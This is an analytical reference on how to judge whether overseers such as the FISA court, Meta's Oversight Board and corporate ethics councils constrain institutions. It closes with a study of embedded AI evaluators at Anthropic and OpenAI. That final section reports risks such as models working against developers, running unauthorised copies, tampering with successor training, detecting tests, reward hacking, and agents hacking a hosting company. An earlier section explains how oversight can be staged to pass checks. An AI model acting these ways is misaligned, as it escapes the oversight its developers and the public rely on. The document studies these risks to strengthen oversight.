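The board's early rulings had some effect. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol, but objected that the company had set no end date. Facebook then set a two-year term and published rules for similar cases. The board was less successful at getting information from Facebook. The company told it that cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra review, affected only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal revealed in September 2021 that the system covered millions of users, and the board complained that Facebook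 had not been fully forthcoming.

By 2025 the board had made more than 300 policy recommendations, and it reported that Meta had acted on about three-quarters. This share is a poor measure of how much the board constrains Meta, because it includes recommendations that Meta was still working on and ones that Meta said it was already following. It also gives a small change in wording the same weight as a change that affects every user.

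The policy changes of January 2025 were a better test. Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the board for a formal opinion. In April, after the new rules had been in force for three months, the board made 17 recommendations. It also criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for publishing nothing about whether it had studied their effects on human rights.

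The board may have been able to overrule Meta on any single post, but a single post matters far less to the company than its rules, and the board's binding power did not extend to those. This is still more power than most councils get, and it is real power for a user whose post Meta wrongly removed. But an outsider who looked only at whether Meta complied with binding rulings would overestimate the board's control over the company.

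### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company or government uses talk of ethics to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, warned in 2018 that ethics was becoming a way to escape regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made the charge of ethics washing in 2019. The group had 52 members, only a few of them ethicists. Metzinger had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he described how others in the group had pressed for softer language until the phrase disappeared.

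The charge contains two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The claim that a council changes nothing has two counterexamples, Axon's restriction on face recognition and Facebook's revised penalty for Trump. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti has warned against "ethics bashing", the mistake of treating every discussion of ethics inside a company as public relations.

The other claim is that a council prevents something stronger, such as a law. This is harder to test, because nobody knows which laws would have passed without company councils. Some American cities banned police use of face recognition in 2019 despite Axon's promise, so the promise did not satisfy everyone. Still, a council can affect legislators. If a company cites its council when it argues against a bill, an evaluator should ask what the council could do if the company ignored it.

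### What resignation, protest and dissolution reveal

Outsiders seldom see a council's private advice, so they may learn most about it when it breaks with the company. A resignation is useful evidence because members give up their access, and often money or status. People who leave after a few weeks have probably learned that they will have no influence. The Axon members stayed for years and left over one decision, which suggests they had believed until then that the company listened. Their earlier success with face recognition supports that reading. If nobody ever resigns, the council may be influential, or its members may not mind being ignored.

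Public protest by members who stay suggests that they are free to speak and think the position is still worth keeping. It is weaker evidence of influence, because members give up less by complaining than by leaving. Meta's Oversight Board could criticize the 2025 changes without losing its trust fund, and Meta could leave the new rules in place. The company's response is more informative than the protest. If members object to several large decisions and the company reverses none of them, their protests make the oversight look real without changing what the company does.

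Institutions sometimes abolish an overseer because it was effective, but they also do so for other reasons. Google's council was dissolved before it had given any advice, and DeepMind's reviewers had nothing left to review after a reorganization. The removals at the privacy board came as a new president was dismissing officials across the government. Dissolution does show that the institution could end the oversight, and members of similar councils will have noticed. To learn whether the overseer had mattered, an evaluator has to look at decisions made before it closed.

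### A test of tenure

The terms of appointment are usually public, so this is one of the easier checks, even when the institution keeps everything else secret.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Term | Who pays | Grounds for removal | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court | The chief justice | Up to seven years, once | Congress | Impeachment, as for other federal judges | Congress |
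| PCLOB | The president, with Senate consent | Six years | Congress | None stated, and Walton's order protecting members is suspended | Congress, or the president in effect by leaving seats empty |
| Inspectors general of large departments | The president, with Senate consent | No fixed term | Congress | Any, after 30 days' notice with detailed reasons | Congress |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees whom Meta appoints | Three years, up to three times | A trust funded by Meta | Misconduct, but not decisions about content | Meta in effect, by adding no more money |
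| Google's 2019 council | Google | None promised | Google | None stated | Google |

The evaluator should check whether anyone outside the institution must approve an appointment, and what happens to a vacant seat. A rule that lets members stay until a successor arrives prevents some gaps. The privacy board's rule allows only one extra year, so Felten's seat would be empty by now even if he had won.

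A long term that can't be renewed gives overseers the least reason to please whoever appointed them. Renewable terms are riskier, especially if the institution decides on renewal shortly after an important ruling. Staggered terms also help, because they stop one new president or chief executive from replacing everyone at once.

The overseer's budget should cover several years and come from someone other than the institution. If the institution has to pay, as it usually does in a company, it should hand over the money in advance and give up the right to reclaim it. The evaluator should then check when the money runs out and who decides what happens after that.

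A rule on removal needs to list the grounds explicitly, since the privacy board's members lost the protection that Walton had inferred from their statute. A good rule also gives the overseer a hearing and names someone outside the institution to decide. It provides for reinstatement too, because the inspectors general won their argument in court and still lost their jobs.

The evaluator should find out who can abolish the oversight body and how much warning they must give. A company can make a council harder to close quietly by promising in its charter to give six months' notice, publish its reasons and let the members issue a last report. The company could still close the council, but the members would have time to tell the public what they had advised and which advice the company had ignored.

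## Combine the checks into one judgment

Few overseers fail every check. DeepMind's reviewers could question staff and publish what they found, but they had no say when the company reorganized. The FISA court can refuse a request, but it depends on the government for its facts. An evaluator judging such a body as a whole has to decide which of its weaknesses matter most.

### Nine overseers compared

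The ratings below are this reference's own, and a reasonable reader could move some of them up or down a level. They follow these rules:

| Feature | Absent | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Hears only what the institution chooses to tell it | Can ask for records or answers, but the institution controls what arrives | Opens files and questions staff of its own choosing |
| Capacity | No staff or time to check anything | Some expertise, but too few people or too little time | Enough skilled people and time to work through the records |
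| Opposing advocate | Nobody has the job of arguing against the institution | Someone does, in cases the overseer picks | Someone does by right, and can appeal |
| Publication | Can't tell the public what it found | Publishes only part, or the institution controls content or timing | Publishes when it chooses, leaving out classified facts |
| Stop power | Can only advise | Can delay the activity or block part of it | Can forbid the activity |
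| Tenure protection | Those it checks can end the oversight at will | Some protection, with ways around it | Those it checks can't remove or defund it |
| Observed constraint | No documented change | A change that was small or late, or had other likely causes | The institution gave up something it wanted because of the overseer |

The constraint rating reflects each body's best-documented case, not its average. The FISA court before 2015 rates as strong because its rulings led the NSA to delete its older Upstream data, even though the judges had missed the phone-records violations for more than two years. Three of the nine bodies have two rows each because their features changed or they worked very differently on different occasions.

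| Overseer | Access | Capacity | Opposing advocate | Publication | Stop power | Tenure protection | Observed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court before 2015 | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| FISA court since 2015 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Congressional leaders briefed on wiretapping | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
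| Senate committee's detention study | Partial | Strong | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| PCLOB with a quorum | Strong | Partial | Absent | Strong | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| PCLOB without a quorum | Strong | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Justice Department inspector general | Strong | Strong | Absent | Strong | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Dutch surveillance board | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
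| Google's 2019 council | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Strong | Partial | Absent | Strong | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Axon's ethics board | Partial | Partial | Absent | Strong | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Partial | Strong | Absent | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |

### What goes with constraint

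If one feature matters most, stop power is the best candidate. The FISA court and the Dutch board are the only two of the nine bodies that can forbid an activity, and the only two with strong constraint. If stop power and constraint were unrelated, the same two bodies would have both by chance once in 36 times. But with six features to try, the chance that at least one would match by luck is as high as one in six. The comparison also favors bodies with stop power, because a refusal leaves a record and quiet advice usually doesn't.

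The power to stop an activity is useless to an overseer who doesn't know what to stop, as the phone-records violations showed. An overseer can also have influence without that power. Axon's board couldn't forbid anything, but Axon still followed its advice on face recognition. Access would be a worse main test of real oversight than the power to stop, since DeepMind's reviewers had more access than the FISA court and left little sign of having changed anything.

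Adding up the features separates overseers with no observed constraint from the rest, but it is much worse at separating partial constraint from strong. Each row gets a total out of 12 when absent counts as 0, partial as 1 and strong as 2. Rows with no observed constraint average 2.5, those with partial constraint 5.8, and those with strong constraint 6.7. The inspector general and Meta's board score 7 each, while the Dutch board scores 6 even though it constrained its government more. Adding also wrongly treats a secure job as a substitute for seeing the files.

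The third possibility is that the weakest feature sets the limit. This can't mean that one absent feature rules out any constraint, because eleven of the twelve rows have at least one absent feature and seven of those eleven still show some constraint. A looser version, in which a weak feature limits oversight without always preventing it, fits the cases better. The FISA court constrained the NSA despite having limited access, but because of that limit its judges mostly acted on problems the government had reported. The leaders briefed on wiretapping lacked almost every feature, and nothing they did made up for it.

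Another body can also supply the power an overseer lacks. Inspectors general get results mostly by publishing reports, angering Congress and the press, or referring cases to law enforcement, according to *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*. The FISA court supplied that power in the Carter Page case, and Congress did so for the privacy board over the phone records.

The cases best fit a mixed explanation. Strong constraint requires both the ability to find out what the institution is doing and the power to stop it, though different bodies can hold them. Tenure affects how long the arrangement lasts. We can't use the table to test the value of an opposing advocate, because only one row includes one.

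### Changes within one body

The FISA court and Google's council differ in almost every way, including the law, the institution, the members and the stakes. It is easier to see what a single feature does by comparing one body before and after a change, because most of these stay the same.

The 2015 law gave the FISA court an amicus panel and required declassification reviews, but it didn't change the court's power to refuse or its tenure protection. The court forced agencies to change their practices both before and after the law, with no obvious increase afterward. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), the study of declassified cases that Chin relied on, supports the same conclusion. This suggests that occasional opposing argument adds less than the power to refuse, but the judges appointed amici too rarely for us to tell what a permanent advocate would do.

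An earlier change may have weakened the court. *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate*, by Mondale, Stein and Fisher, argues that amendments to FISA after September 11 made it harder for the judges to act as an impartial check. Walter Mondale, the former vice president, had served on the Church Committee and helped pass the 1978 law, so he had reason to prefer the original design. Still, the table's single "strong" rating hides a change in the court's work. The court has always been able to refuse, but since 2008 many of its most important rulings have concerned yearly rules instead of individual targets.

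The Department of Homeland Security provides a cleaner test of access. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the department's inspector general told Congress that the department had revoked or denied the office's access to at least eight databases, hindering or halting audits and investigations, one of them criminal. The office still had a legal right to the files. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it is good evidence that losing access alone can make an overseer much less useful. The law also lets the defense secretary block an inspector general's review on national security grounds, according to The Daily Beast's *The Signalgate Scandal Could Still Get Much Worse for Pete Hegseth* (2025).

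The privacy board's loss of its quorum is harder to interpret. Its staff still wrote a classified report in 2026, so the board seems to have kept its access. But the loss changed whose judgment the board could express, and the 2026 report was more favorable to Section 702 than the 2023 report. The 2024 reforms may justify some of that change. Even a quorum had not guaranteed the board influence, as the failed warrant proposal showed.

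Comparing two oversight bodies can be fair if they examine the same thing at the same time. In 2026 the FISA court objected to the agencies' filter tools, while the privacy board's staff judged that one of them had probably posed little risk. The president and the surveillance program were the same, but the judges had secure posts and the board had lost most of its members. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, because the staff were reviewing the rules from 2025 and the court reportedly knew about a second filter. Still, the mood in Washington can't easily explain the whole difference.

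### Why the evidence is weak

Nine bodies are too few to separate the effects of six features, and they are not a random sample. Most are famous because something went wrong. Born and Leigh's *Democratic accountability of intelligence services* compares eleven democracies and reports that scandals were the main reason for reform in Australia, Canada, Norway and the United States. An overseer that quietly prevented trouble would probably not be on the list, and its greatest effect might be a plan that officials dropped and never mentioned.

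Legislators also tend to strengthen oversight after it has failed, as Congress did in 1978 and 2015. Strong safeguards are therefore found where the problems were worst, much as patients on strong medicine tend to be sicker than other people. Simply comparing institutions with and without a safeguard could make a useful one look useless or even harmful.

Political climate is a serious rival explanation, since a public that cares about privacy may produce both strong overseers and well-behaved agencies. Mondale and his coauthors describe officials overreaching in times of crisis, and Congress reforming the system after Watergate and then loosening it after September 11. The climate probably explains when Congress acts, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation because the Church Committee found abuses under all six administrations it examined, from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard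 Nixon's. It also doesn't explain why Congress ended only one of the two programs that Snowden exposed in the same week.

The table also leaves out an agency's own controls. Lester finds that these stay fairly strong and stable, while outside oversight breaks down at particular moments. An agency may behave well because of its lawyers or its culture, and an evaluator who sees only the good behavior could credit a committee that did nothing.

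### What studies of other countries add

The table above is more useful for finding a body's weak points than for ranking it. Researchers who compare countries are wary of overall scores. In *Upping the Ante on Bulk Surveillance*, Wetzling and Vieth (2018) drew good practices from 13 countries but refused to rate whole national systems, because too many factors affect them. They call a comprehensive law necessary but not sufficient. In *Making Intelligence Accountable*, Born and Leigh (2005) also reject a single model for every country, and note that accountability depends on political culture as well as rules.

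*Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017) supports the mixed explanation most directly. The report, by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on more than 70 interviews in seven countries. The experts considered it essential that overseers have full access and be able to use it. One inspector said overseers should not depend on an agency that offers to show them "only these 10 files". FRA also calls the power to make binding decisions vital, but by its count only three of the five EU countries that then had detailed laws on large-scale surveillance of communications gave their oversight bodies some form of binding power.

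A large majority of the people FRA interviewed said overseers needed more technical expertise. This is more believable than what overseers said about their own independence. Almost all overseers said they could resist outside influence, but some lawyers, academics and civil society groups doubted it. An evaluator should treat an overseer's praise of itself much like an institution's praise of itself.

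Born and Leigh's eleven-country comparison reports that only 12 members of the US House used their right to read the classified version of the 2006 intelligence bill, which passed by 327 votes to 96. Members who read it could not have discussed the secret parts in debate, even if the press had already reported them. So access can go unused because using it has drawbacks, which can't be seen from the legal right alone.

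Born and Leigh also worry that judges become "case hardened" after seeing too many secret applications, and they take low refusal rates in Canada and the United States as a reason to doubt the judges' independence. The worry is reasonable, but low refusal rates are weak evidence for it.

Some countries have safeguards worth testing elsewhere. In Norway, an intelligence official who willfully refuses to answer the oversight committee can go to prison for up to a year. The Dutch military intelligence service has a small "Devil's Advocate" office that argues against selected reports and internal procedures, according to Wetzling and Vieth. The office is part of the service, so it can't replace an outside opponent, but it may catch errors before outsiders see them.

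### An assessment procedure

An evaluator should begin with the overseer's remit, because excellent oversight of one program is not evidence about another that the overseer isn't allowed to examine. The evaluator should then look for a decision that the institution changed. The overseer's formal powers come after that, since they help explain why the institution is constrained but don't prove that it is.

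| Question, in order | Documents to request | Answer that should end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the remit cover the activity? | The statute or charter, and a list of the institution's systems, contractors and programs | No. The activity has no oversight from this body |
| 2. What has the institution given up because of the overseer? | Drafts from before and after review, orders, and records of deleted data or abandoned plans | A costly change that independent records trace to the overseer. Constraint was real in that case |
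| 3. Who can stop the activity, and what can the institution do next? | The last refusal, any appeal, and records of what the institution did in the following year | None alone. If only another body can stop it, check whether that body listens |
| 4. Who chooses what the overseer sees? | Access logs, rejected requests and the method for choosing samples | The overseer hears only briefings, can't consult anyone and can't alert a body with power. Treat it as theater |
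| 5. Who does the checking, and does anyone argue back? | Staff numbers by skill, hours spent on records, and cases with an opposing advocate | None alone |
| 6. What can the public learn, and when? | Dates of findings and their release, and a list of what the institution removed | None alone |
| 7. Who can remove or defund the overseer? | Terms of appointment, budgets, vacancies and past dismissals | None alone, but a recent purge means that earlier evidence may be out of date |

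"End the inquiry" means the evaluator can answer the question for that activity and period. The deletion of Upstream data shows that the FISA court constrained the NSA at least once, but the evaluator would need other evidence to judge whether the court is constraining the FBI today.

The verdict should say how confident the evaluator is and why. High confidence requires a change confirmed by records from outside both the overseer and the institution, or one that the institution tried and failed to prevent. Confidence is moderate if the only accounts come from those two bodies, or if something else could plausibly have caused the change. Confidence should be low if the evidence consists only of formal powers and published reports. If the institution has withheld the relevant records, the verdict should be "unknown", with a list of what was withheld.

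For example, an evaluator could be highly confident that the FISA court made the FBI record its reasons for searching for information about Americans, because the government appealed and lost. The evaluator should have low confidence about how much the court contributed to the later fall in searches, which had several possible causes. The evaluator should also name evidence that would change the judgment, such as a memo showing that the FBI had already planned the new rule.

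### How to pass the test without changing anything

Suppose an agency wants a good rating but doesn't want to change its work. It could give the overseer every document, without an index, and run the sensitive program on a contractor's system that isn't on the list. It could pay for a large staff of lawyers who can't read the software. It could welcome an opposing advocate but make sure the difficult questions come up in cases the advocate never joins.

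Refusals are also easy to arrange. An agency could submit a few proposals it doesn't care about and let the overseer reject them. The Justice Department has wanted a refusal before, in 1981. An agency can also inflate its record of following advice by accepting recommendations to do things it was already doing.

Some safeguards become ceremonial even when no one intends to deceive. Dutch law requires separate approval for three stages of bulk surveillance. Experts cited by Wetzling and Vieth warned that the stages run in parallel, so officials might get all three approvals at once, which would defeat the purpose of separating them. Telling a committee about an operation in advance can also weaken oversight. Born and Leigh note that members who knew and said nothing are in a poor position to criticize it later.

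An evaluator's best protection against staged oversight is to choose the test and not announce it. The evaluator can pick a recent decision that mattered to the institution, interview former staff, and trace funding and data to see whether a refused activity continued elsewhere. For each refusal, the evaluator should ask what the institution lost and whether anyone there had fought to keep it. An agency can fake a disagreement, but it has little reason to give up something it badly wants just to improve its rating.

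## Judge the outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outside groups have tested AI models for several years, usually by examining a finished model shortly before its release. In fall 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, began bringing some of these groups inside. These embedded evaluators can examine unreleased models and training records. One group, METR, has agreements with both companies. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do and assesses the risks.

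### What a test of the finished model misses

In late September, Apollo Research, a group that checks whether AI models work against their developers, made the case for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies use their models internally long before releasing them. During that time, a model with harmful aims could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before release would come too late to prevent either.

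Risk also depends on the company's procedures. Its monitoring software may not cover every place where staff use the model, and staff may ignore the alarms it raises. Questioning the model won't reveal either problem. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test may not continue afterward.

Apollo's main example is an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally tested. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident does support it. The FISA court had a similar difficulty because it couldn't judge whole programs from documents alone.

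### The September pledges

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did.

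Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies also signed a White House accord that month committing them to use outside auditors or evaluators. The pledges are a useful standard for judging what followed because the companies themselves chose the words "employee-like".

### METR at Anthropic

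Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see this unpublished material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

Six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

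#### The November assessment

On November 5 METR published its first major assessment based on this kind of access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

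METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

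Readers can't check much of the evaluators' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

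Anthropic's reason is plausible, because describing how a company sped up its research could help competitors do the same. But redactions made only for that reason can still remove most of what a skeptical reader needs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous group from one that is too friendly to the company.

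In an earlier review, in October, three METR staff assessed another part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic therefore had more formal power over publication in the review where it removed nothing. It probably removed nothing because those reviewers had seen much less that was worth hiding. Evaluators with better access should expect more redactions, so counting redactions is a poor way to compare two arrangements.

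#### Public and private versions

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up in research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

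The public statement was not false, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. An outsider could not have known about that doubt. Senate staff did the same kind of checking for their detention study when they compared CIA cables with what the agency had told Congress, though they found far more serious discrepancies.

METR then disagreed with the company on a more important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR acted much like an opposing advocate in court, looking for weak points in the company's written case. But Anthropic, which argues the other side, also decides whether METR is right, whereas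 in court a judge would decide.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. Each group has its own subject and can see only what its agreement covers.

METR is to look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards. METR may set its own priorities within that run, sample models saved at different stages, and read OpenAI's monitoring records. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring itself.

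Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but a group that mainly helps the company's researchers isn't much of an outside check on them.

#### Transluce's terms

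Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most useful account of its working conditions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). They can read transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

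Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it before publication and ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. These rights matter because refusing access hurts the company when the public can read about it.

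A stricter rule forbids Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Transluce can therefore examine the risks from unreleased models, which were a large part of the reason for bringing evaluators inside, but it can't tell the public what it finds. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Like the secret briefings on wiretapping, this helps only if the recipients are willing and able to act on what they learn.

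#### Apollo's terms

Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they would examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

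Apollo's terms restrict its use of employees' statements even more. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm the shutdown. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

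This rule has a sensible reason, since an employee can be mistaken about a system that another team runs, but it makes informal knowledge much less useful. Under such terms, the Justice Department's auditors would have needed the FBI's confirmation or some other proof to publish what FBI agents told them about skipping checks.

### The arrangements compared

| Feature | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
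|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone could tell |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | Selected models and records, with approved staff contacts |
| Capacity | Six people | Approved staff for six weeks | Six people for four months |
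| Opposing advocate | None, though METR criticizes the company's risk reports | None | None |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Redactions on request, and nothing on internal-only models | Redactions on request, and limits on using employees' statements |
| Stop power | None | None | None |
| Tenure protection | None in law | None after the pilot, though both sides intend a follow-up | None in law |

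By the standards used earlier for courts, committees and councils, METR's access at Anthropic is strong and the access at OpenAI is partial. Publication is partial at both. None of the three arrangements includes the power to stop work or legal protection against being ended. DeepMind Health's reviewers also lacked both, which left them with little visible effect despite good access.

Capacity is harder to rate. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Six people working full time for four months would give Apollo nearly four times that, so OpenAI's pilot could involve more checking even though it is narrower. The extra time won't let Apollo check records it is not allowed to see.

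#### Standards for evaluators

Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions in outside evaluations. If other groups use it too, readers could compare the access and independence that each company allowed. The standard could also help evaluators refuse bad terms, since companies would find it harder to present them as normal.

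Companies may come to treat meeting a minimum standard as proof of good oversight, a problem familiar from Lauren Edelman's work on employers. But an evaluator can have every condition the standard lists and still examine the wrong system.

Apollo's own principles are more demanding and call for access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo also insists on "meta-transparency", the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Before the pilot, Apollo said that OpenAI's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it agreed to take part. OpenAI therefore benefits from Apollo's good reputation even though Apollo considers the arrangement inadequate. But Apollo would have learned less by refusing, and it was at least open about the shortfall.

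### The dispute over OpenAI's access

Several researchers argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to, and that Apollo's evaluators must inform the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

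Access to staff messages would be valuable because evaluators can only request documents they know to ask for, and the FISA court didn't know to ask about the NSA's bundled messages. Staff conversations can also reveal problems that appear in no official record. They contain personal matters and business secrets too, which is a reason to control how evaluators use the messages but not a strong reason to withhold them entirely.

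OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These answers are reasonable for a first pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised something different two months earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't fulfill the pledge.

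The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterization.

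Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the agreement. But OpenAI's November description promised Apollo access to several models, public and unreleased, and to records of training and monitoring. If Meinke is right, the company is offering less than it announced. The public dispute does count in favor of the terms, because an evaluator without the right to describe its limits might have had to stay silent.

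#### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI also dismissed three researchers over allegations that they had shared information with METR. The researchers dispute the allegations, and there is too little public evidence to say whose account is correct. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who discloses its secrets without permission, and an official evaluation program does not authorize every disclosure.

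Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful. Someone who notices a problem may not know whether telling an evaluator counts as helping with an approved assessment or as leaking. A list of approved contacts adds to that worry, because anyone not on it has to come to the company's attention to talk. OpenAI could reduce the problem by promising in writing that staff may report safety concerns to any embedded evaluator without punishment. An evaluator should ask for this promise and check what happens to the people who rely on it.

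### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, flatly denies in an essay that METR can meaningfully check Anthropic. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, but most of the objections still apply.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, which is a good rule but doesn't cover friendship.

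METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that these can be worth millions of dollars. METR used the tokens for the November assessment mostly to analyze data, so they were closer to a free workspace than to a fee. Still, a group that relies on free tokens for its wider research would lose that support if the relationship ended. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND program to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits there is no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

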